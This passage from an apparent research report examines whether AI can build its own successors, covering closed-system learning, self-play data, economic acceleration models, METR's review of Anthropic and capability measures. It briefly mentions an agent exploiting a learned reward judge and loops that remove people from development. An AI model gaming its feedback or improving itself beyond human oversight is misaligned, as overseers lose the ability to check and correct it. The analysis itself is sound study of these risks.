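Even the original version makes an exception for systems whose ground truth is part of "a formal, executable environment", such as a game engine or a compiler. Much of AI development takes place in such an environment. A training program either runs or crashes, and a computer can measure how well the resulting model predicts text it has not seen. The exception does not cover a learned model used as a judge, because it can drift too.

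Zenil's remedy, symbolic model synthesis, includes a search for short programs that reproduce the data. Given the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, a purely statistical learner might reproduce only those four. The program "print the even numbers" also produces 10 and 12. A program is also less likely to drift, because small errors seldom make a different program the best explanation.

The original paper claimed that this method escapes the data-processing inequality because it adds a preference for short programs to what the data contain. The revised version rightly withdraws the claim, since that preference is a guess about the world and may be wrong. For example, "add 2 each time" and "repeat 2, 4, 6, 8" are both short programs that fit the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, and only another number from outside can show which is right. The method may make much better use of the evidence a loop already has, but it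 doesn't replace new evidence.

### Schaul's argument for a closed system

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, comes to a much more optimistic conclusion. Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, imagines a closed system that contains an agent and everything the agent learns from. An observer outside measures the agent's performance but cannot send the result back in. Schaul argues that the agent can master any capability the observer wants, on three conditions:

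- Feedback: the system gives the agent enough information to learn from, and this feedback stays aligned with what the observer wants.
- Coverage: the agent's experience remains broad enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- Scale: the agent has enough capacity, computing power and time.

Schaul treats scale as a practical problem that more computers may solve. Feedback is harder, and he concedes that no training method for language models in 2024 provided it. Predicting the next word gives a reliable signal, but that signal is only loosely related to usefulness. Human ratings are closer to what people want, but they come from outside the system. A model trained to imitate those ratings could supply them from inside the system, but the agent might learn to exploit it.

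Good feedback does not guarantee coverage either. An agent that receives the right score for everything it tries may never try the best thing.

Schaul therefore proposes that the agent play many "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with fixed rules and a score. It is easier to design a reliable score for one narrow game than for the whole of language. A separate critic would decide which games are worth playing, possibly after seeing what the agent learned from them. The agent might eventually invent its own games, though how to keep those games varied and aligned is an open question.

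One of his examples is an agent that proves mathematical statements, checks the proofs with Lean, and collects useful intermediate results until it proves the Riemann hypothesis. The proof that Alpöge and Claude completed in November 2026 did not test such a closed system, because a mathematician guided the work and Claude had learned from human writing.

Zenil and Schaul disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they define the closed system differently. Schaul includes the proof checker Lean in it, while Zenil would count Lean as an independent source of truth. Under either definition, a model with access to Lean can get better at proving theorems, and a model that grades its own essays is likely to degrade.

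The argument from information theory also has a gap, because the data-processing inequality limits how much information a system has, but not how well the system can use it. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, yet no player has time to work it out from the rules alone. Through self-play, a program can turn computing power into a network that finds good moves quickly. A closed system can therefore become far more capable without learning any new facts about the outside world. But it cannot learn from self-play who won yesterday's election or how often a new type of chip fails.

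### Evidence that needs no person

The loops that developers actually run are seldom sealed. They have several sources of correction, most of which work without a person:

| Source | What it can correct | Does a person have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own unfiltered output | Nothing | No |
| Running code | Wrong predictions about what a program does | No |
| A proof checker | Invalid proofs | No |
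| Training experiments | Wrong predictions about which recipe works better | No |
| Records of use | Wrong assumptions about what users need and where the model fails | Users do, but developers need not |
| Human ratings | Wrong assumptions about what people want | Yes |

Training experiments matter most for building a successor. When Karpathy's agent changed a training script, each five-minute run could prove its idea wrong without a person supplying the answer. An agent can learn a great deal about how to train models this way because training happens inside the data centre.

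Usage records come from customers using the models for their own purposes, not supervising the next model, so the records count as a supply for a software loop, like chips and electricity. A company that kept its best models for internal use would get much less of this data.

Human ratings are harder to replace. Checking whether a successor has the aims people intended requires knowing what they intended, so at least some of the evidence has to come from people. Old ratings can be reused for a while, but more capable successors will face choices that nobody has rated.

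### How far self-made training data can go

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tried to train a model with almost no outside input, starting from two small transformers with random weights. One, the generator, wrote short programs for a simple universal machine, and the other learned to predict their output. The generator was rewarded when a program's output built on what the learner had recently been learning. Rewarding difficulty instead would have favored random noise, which is hard to predict but gives the learner nothing to learn.

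Neither the generator nor the learner trained on natural data, but the learner became steadily better at predicting real text, images and music as the researchers used more computing power for self-play. Training on random programs in the same language helped much less. The generator had found a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, whereas a sample of 164 million random programs contained none.

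Cowsik and colleagues suggest that the learner picks up general patterns, such as copying and nesting, that occur both in programs and in the world. They accept that it cannot learn particular facts this way. The researchers also used real text and DNA sequences to choose the training settings, so the loop had some outside help. All the models had fewer than 25 million weights, so it is uncertain whether the method would help a frontier model.

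Most work on self-generated data starts with a model that has already learned from human text. One copy of the model typically invents problems and another tries to solve them. The gains often level off quickly. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, reports that performance peaked after about 50 training steps and hardly improved after the second round. According to *SPADE* (2026), a similar system called R-Zero also plateaued after a few rounds. *SPACE* (2025) found that three earlier methods improved a model's mathematics at first and then made it worse.

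Other loops have kept improving for longer. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model that handles images and text raised its score on visual mathematics from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and its average performance was still improving after five.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) attributes such plateaus to a shortage of new information that the model can learn. The model learns little from problems it can already solve or from problems far beyond its ability. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) adds that once the useful information runs out, further training has much the same effect as distilling the model into itself.

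An experiment in geospatial reasoning supports this explanation. *RemoteZero* (2026) describes a model that trained itself without labelled answers and had nearly stopped improving by the sixth round. When the researchers doubled the number of questions at each step, the model kept improving. The new questions needed no human labels, but they came from an existing dataset, not from the model.

In *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026), a model supplied the new questions too. Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights, wrote short programs in the language Lua and tried four times to predict what each would print. Any program it got wrong at least once went into a training set, along with the correct answer from the Lua interpreter. Each round trained the original model afresh on the whole set, which grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100. On a new exam of 2,340 questions, the original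 model scored 8.3%, and the models from the three rounds scored 8.7%, 13.8% and 16.7%.

The improved models proposed the later programs, and they might have been better at finding useful ones. To test this, Schröder trained the original model once on 2,100 programs it had proposed itself, and it scored 14.6%. The remaining 2.1-point difference could be chance. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from more checked examples, whichever version of the model proposed them. The same loop brought no gain on tasks from software repositories or for an agent with 27 billion weights.

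## Whether AI help speeds up AI progress enough to sustain itself

In Schröder's experiment, the improved models were at best slightly better than the original at finding material for the next round. Such a loop can run for a long time, but it speeds up only if each generation helps more with the next. Measurements from the leading companies are mixed on whether this is happening. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, mostly because of AI. Google DeepMind has reported no significant speed-up, while one of OpenAI's internal measures has been improving seven times faster since early 2026.

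### The ceiling on partial automation

By Amdahl's law, if AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose AI works ten times faster than people and takes over 80% of the work. People still need 20% of the original time and AI needs 8%, so the whole process takes 28% as long and runs about 3.6 times faster. If AI takes over 95% of the work, the process runs about 6.9 times faster.

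| Share of work automated | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

With very fast AI, automating the last few per cent of the work raises the overall speed the most. Automating the first half only doubles the speed, while going from 95% to 99% automation triples it.

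Amdahl's law assumes that a project consists of the same tasks before and after automation, but people reorganise their work when some tasks become faster. Suppose writing code takes a third of a researcher's time, and AI makes it eight times faster. The researcher would then finish the same work 1.4 times faster. But the researcher could also keep spending a third of the time on code, produce eight times as much, and use the extra code to save effort elsewhere, perhaps by testing fifty versions of an idea instead of working out which one to test. In a common economic model of such substitution, the researcher's output doubles (8^(1/3) = 2).

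*Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) applies standard economic assumptions to Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code as before. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably make the company's researchers more than twice as productive. The eightfold figure overstates the gain, as Anthropic warns. Reorganising work around agents can also create more work. For example, Anthropic's engineers could no longer review all the code that its agents wrote.

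*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites surveys in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times from AI, and Anthropic staff who used Claude Mythos Preview reported gains of about 4 times. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true fourfold gain would mean that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster without AI. The post describes this as very unlikely.

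Even a true fourfold gain in research speed might not keep growing. If AI then stopped improving as a researcher, progress would continue at the new pace without accelerating.

### When growth sustains itself

Cunningham and his co-authors, most of them economists, avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people define it in so many ways. They ask instead when AI progress would show "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and chips. They start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, which in its simplest form is:

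growth rate of *A* = *c* · *R*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*)

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency. If it doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computing power.
- *R* is the research input, which combines the work of people and AI systems with the computing power they use for experiments.
- *λ* (lambda) describes how strongly growth responds to more research. If *λ* is 0.5, four times as much research only doubles the growth rate, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.
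- *β* (beta) describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, then once efficiency has quadrupled, the same amount of research produces half the growth rate.
- *c* is a constant that sets the scale.

If people do all the research, *R* grows as fast as companies can hire researchers and buy chips. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort, because the easy ideas were found first. AI adds a feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce better AI systems, which do more of the research. In the simplest case, *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), so growth accelerates only when *λ* exceeds *β*.

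For example, if *λ* is 0.8, *β* is 0.5 and efficiency first takes 12 months to double, the next three doublings take about 9.7, 7.9 and 6.4 months. If the intervals kept shrinking at this rate, efficiency would become infinite in a little over five years, so in practice some other limit would stop the process first. If the two values are swapped, the doublings after the first take 14.8, 18.2 and 22.4 months. AI does a growing amount of research in both cases, but in the second, the problems get harder faster than the AI improves.

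### How scarce computing power weakens the loop

The assumption that *R* rises in proportion to *A* is generous. Better algorithms give a company more capable AI researchers, but these still need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. If *R* instead grows in proportion to *A*^*φ*, where *φ* (phi) is below 1, growth accelerates only if *φλ* exceeds *β*. In the example with *λ* at 0.8 and *β* at 0.5, *φ* has to be above 0.625, so a moderate shortage of chips would be enough to turn the acceleration into a slowdown.

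How far *φ* falls depends on whether good thinking can replace experiments. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, doubling the number of AI researchers achieves nothing without more chips. But if better researchers can tell in advance which ideas will fail, they get more out of the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure this from companies' past spending was inconclusive. By one estimate, experiments and other research runs used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs used only 10%.

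More efficient algorithms relieve some of the shortage of compute, because they also let experiments use less of it. This helps most with small experiments, but their results may not hold for frontier models, which keep growing.

Some algorithms also help only in large models. In one analysis, pretraining algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale but 2.5 times as efficient at the frontier. In the extreme case, better algorithms would eventually need more computing power than was available for training, and automated researchers would produce designs that nobody could use. But the pattern may simply reflect what people chose to work on. Companies expected to have more chips each year, so they had little reason to look for methods that work without more chips. If chips became scarce, AI researchers might look for such methods and find them.

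Companies can also buy more chips with the money that better models earn. This is another feedback loop, but a slow one, because it depends on factories, power stations and public consent. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Spurts that run out

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work, and by Amdahl's law the other parts then limit the overall speedup. Some processes can improve only so far. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

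Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. The harvest speeds up at first, then slows once the low fruit is gone. The early speedup can look just like the start of self-sustaining acceleration, and observers can tell the two apart only later, when a taller robot either arrives or does not. For AI, the taller robot would be a new model, so whether the acceleration sustains itself depends on whether each model's easy gains are large enough to produce a model that can make gains the previous one could not.

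### An estimate of the feedback so far

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate whether the loop is strong enough today. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research input have each about tripled every year. In the Jones model, this steady growth implies that *λ* and *β* are about equal, so the loop sustains itself only if AI makes research input grow faster than efficiency does.

To check this, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Tripling a model's efficiency adds about 7 points. For research input to triple as well, each point has to raise it by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

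The evidence suggests a smaller gain. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside its first coding agent in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. If AI has since made staff four times as productive, as Anthropic's survey suggested, each point has raised productivity by about 9%. At that rate, tripling efficiency would not quite double the research input, and growth would slow unless the company added people or chips.

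This result could easily be wrong in either direction. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and making staff more productive does not raise research output by the same factor, because experiments still take time and chips. But 9% is an average, and AI's contribution has been rising. If the entire gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate is that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%. But research input may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

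Two of the paper's co-authors call its calibration "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026). They list several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research.

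### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Later in 2026, METR saw much of this kind of data at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR placed a small team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that donations fund METR.

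METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes scores for models the company has not released. Since October 2025, these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing METR's data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. This estimate does not cover research judgement, the ability most in doubt, because research judgement is not a well-specified task.

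METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks causes other than AI played a larger part in late 2025.

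By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. As a rough check, Amdahl's law implies that even if Claude had done that share instantly, the whole would have run only about 1.35 times faster. If AI accounts for most of a doubling, much of its contribution must come from helping with work that people lead, or from letting them organise the work differently.

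Outsiders cannot fully follow METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz infers that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions make it especially hard to judge whether the acceleration can continue. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent a further speed-up over the next year, but Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks, presumably including computing power.

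The result surprised many people who follow the field closely. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and his co-authors cite, the median probability that the growth rate of effective computing power (chips and algorithms combined) would triple by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among skilled general forecasters. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that their catastrophic risk was low.

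### Other explanations for the speed-up

A faster trend at one company need not come from AI doing research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These models are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic had no such speed-up in 2024 but had one of similar size in late 2025. On this account, both companies got a one-time gain from the same method, and Anthropic got it later.

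Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI capability accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, did not. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions like these. If so, a new training method can speed up progress on some tasks but not others.

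*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) suggests another alternative, in which Anthropic's scores jumped once when the company introduced the larger Mythos models and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. This fits METR's published data well and still leaves room for AI help, but less. A jump alone would not fit, because the unreleased models continue the steeper trend.

Nostalgebraist's explanation is consistent with METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. It does less to explain why METR, which saw the internal evidence, credits AI with most of the acceleration a year later. The published scores cannot settle the matter, since a better training method and better AI researchers would both make scores rise faster. Settling it would take evidence of where the improvements came from, which is the kind a company is most likely to keep secret.

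### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

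Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to contradict this when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November. He meant that AI was helping to build its successors, with people still involved. The October report had suggested that this help played a smaller role.

Both statements can be true in the Jones model. If ideas get harder to find, research input has to keep growing just to keep progress steady. AI could supply much of that growth, and so be a major cause of the lab's progress, while the trend stayed straight. Without AI, progress might have slowed. But a steady trend could also mean that AI contributed little and the company's growing supply of chips drove the progress. The index alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, and Kavukcuoglu gave no figures.

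### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of record. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as proposing that all developers could use pretraining loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen.

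At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average of −log(*q*), where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would give the same loss, which is 2 in this example, and lower is better for both measures.

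*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR on 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unpublished sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. In natural logarithms, these rates correspond to perplexity falling by 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown, because each further increase in computing power normally reduces the loss by less.

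The steeper line covers less than a year and only a few models, so its exact slope means little. The faster decline can also be explained without AI doing the research. *gw's Shortform* (2026) proposes that OpenAI struggled for about two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem in early 2026 and could apply two years of accumulated human research at once, using computing power that was already available. Gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat". If it is right, the loss should return to a slower trend once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas the fast decline might continue if AI is finding the improvements.

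Lower loss also does not translate directly into ability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. A company can therefore make its models much more capable with hardly any change in pretraining loss.

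The reverse also seems possible, since OpenAI's pretraining loss broke its trend in 2026 but broader capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible reason, which METR offered only as a hypothesis in a note of 5 December. Models differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance to reason at length before answering. Capability indexes include this difference, but pretraining loss misses it because it measures the prediction of one token at a time.

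### How the three records fit together

The doubling at Anthropic, the steady progress at Google DeepMind and the sevenfold change at OpenAI come from different measures. Anthropic and DeepMind each use their own index, which combines scores on tasks. OpenAI's record tracks loss on code during one stage of training. A sevenfold faster fall in that loss could easily mean only a modest gain in what the finished model can do.

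The companies may also have been at different stages. A method that one company adopted in 2024 can make another's trend steeper in 2025, and a company that fixes a long-standing problem with pretraining gets a sudden benefit that its competitors do not. Companies also differ in how much computing power they have and how they organise their research. AI help would therefore speed up progress much more at a company where writing and testing code had been the main obstacle than at one where researchers were already waiting for chips.

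Together, the records make it likely that AI is speeding up research in at least some companies, but they do not show that the speed-up sustains itself. That would require progress to keep accelerating while staff and chips stayed constant, and all three companies have been adding chips. Even a year of doubled progress could be a single large spurt, and Cunningham and his co-authors roughly estimate that the feedback is below the threshold, though not by a safe margin.

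Acceleration alone also doesn't show that AI systems are getting closer to building their successors without humans. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration assumes a constant amount of human labour, which need not be zero. A company with a fixed staff of a thousand could meet it even if those people still chose every research direction and approved every training run, as long as each generation of AI made their work productive enough. Progress might then stop if they stopped working.

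A loop could also close without accelerating. Agents might carry out every step from design to deployment and hand the work to their successors, yet *β* could still exceed *φλ* and each improvement could take longer than the last. I. J. Good expected a machine that could design better machines to cause an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that this does not follow if ideas become harder to find or the loop runs into a bottleneck. A slow closed loop would still remove people from the process, but someone who tracked only the speed of progress would see nothing unusual.

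## How to measure progress toward full closure

People measure four things when they ask how close AI systems are to building their own successors: speed, capability on isolated tasks, the share of the real work a system finishes unaided, and whether its successor can repeat the cycle. Success on one does not guarantee success on the others. An agent can get the top score on every coding test while engineers still have to fix its training runs. A company can automate nine steps out of ten and still need people for the tenth. A system might also build one good successor that cannot build another.

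### Graded scales

Several groups have proposed scales for how far the loop has closed. One comes from *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by 35 Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes its five levels:

- Level 1: AI carries out improvements that people designed.
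- Level 2: AI diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
- Levels 3 and 4: AI takes over decisions about what the model learns next and how it adapts after deployment.
- Level 5: AI can redesign the improvement process itself.

The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels. They put 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9% at Level 5.

The levels describe which decisions an AI system makes, not how much help it needs. Even at Level 5, people may set the objectives, protect the tests, grant resources and veto releases. A program that rewrites its own search procedure could qualify for Level 5 even if an engineer had to restart it after every crash. An agent that trained one successor after another from a human-written recipe would stay at Level 1, even if it needed no help. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, uses the scale cautiously, placing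 its own system at the first three levels and calling a gain self-improvement only where a control run provides a baseline.

The survey of 1,250 papers that ranked evaluators by reliability also grades how closed each loop is, from a human in the loop to fully closed. These grades bear more directly on human intervention than the evaluator ranking does. But the survey assigned them from keywords in titles and abstracts, as *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) points out, so a grade partly reflects how researchers describe their work. The grade is also a poor measure of how much of AI development the loop includes. A program that only refines its own prompts may be fully closed, and so receive a higher grade than a company that trains frontier models with agents and a few human approvals.

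*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) avoids this problem by grading what improves separately from who drives the improvement. It distinguishes between a better answer to one task, a lasting improvement to the system, and an improvement to the process that produces improvements. It also covers whether later generations inherit that process, which can't be shown by grading one system at one moment.

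### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent six times on every task, then fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. In its simplest form, the curve is:

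*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is eight hours and *k* is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

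*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working year in about 20 months. Building a frontier model takes a large team more than a year of combined work, so the trend seems to lead to full closure.

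METR's time horizon is a limited measure of progress toward full closure because its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and usually an automatic score. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not what someone who already knows the project could do. Its follow-up work found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. The horizon also measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can work without help.

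AI time horizons are less exact than the famous plot of them suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend is more trustworthy than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

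Tests also have too few tasks that are hard enough for the best models. In March 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to spend days or weeks on each one to establish how long it takes, and METR has had to guess the times for many of its longest tasks.

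METR extended its tests in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's researchers found none of the designs clearly useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation result matters more for full closure, because a system working without humans has to write new tests when the old ones become too easy.

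### Research benchmarks

AI research benchmarks are closer to the work of building a successor than general software tasks are. RE-Bench covers machine-learning research engineering, MLE-bench covers machine-learning engineering, and PaperBench tests how well agents replicate published research. METR includes RE-Bench in its time-horizon suite, so a model's RE-Bench results count toward its time horizon.

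Scores now vary widely with the kind of work. Agents score close to 100% on the reproductions in CORE-Bench but 82% at best in Hong's test of real work at Epoch AI, and they did even worse at designing evaluations for METR. A single "AI research score" that averaged these results would rise as models mastered reproduction, and would hide the weakness most likely to prevent full closure.

Companies also have trouble with saturated tests. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research no longer distinguish between its strongest models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report. These tests can still rule a system out, since an agent that fails basic research tasks cannot build a successor, but passing them all does not show that an agent can build one.

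### Chained reliability

Building a successor takes many steps, and a small failure rate at each adds up. Suppose a cycle has ten steps, each succeeds independently, and any failure ruins the cycle. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole cycle succeeds with a probability of 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 99% per step, the probability is about 90%.

| Number of steps | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
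|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 0.004% | 37% |

The row for 100 steps also describes ten generations of a ten-step cycle. An agent with 99% reliability per step would usually complete one generation, but would complete ten in a row only about a third of the time. An agent attempting ten tasks at its 50% time horizon would complete all of them about once in a thousand attempts.

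Real cycles differ from this example in two ways. First, errors often occur together. Suppose nine runs in ten have a 99% success rate at each step, while the tenth starts from a bad configuration that lowers the rate to 59%. The average is still 95% per step, but the chance of completing all ten steps rises from 60% to about 81%, because most of the failures occur in the same few runs.

Second, an agent can repair mistakes. If it notices 80% of its failures and retries each of those steps once, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 98.8%, and it completes about 89% of ten-step cycles.

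Repair is much less effective when failures are correlated, however. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its time horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the mixed third. A reviewer built on the same model may also miss the same errors, which then pass to the successor. The relevant measure for closure is therefore the success rate after repair over whole cycles, and it has to count failures the system did not notice.

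### Company thresholds

AI companies measure progress toward automated research partly because their safety policies tie precautions to it. According to The Rundown AI, the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 sets a threshold that would be crossed if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research sharply accelerated the company's progress.

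*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two-part test for acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The change must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

The test has proved difficult to apply. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator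 implied a factor of 1.97.

METR thought the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly already crossed this early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, concluded from METR's later estimate of roughly doubled progress that Anthropic had already met it.

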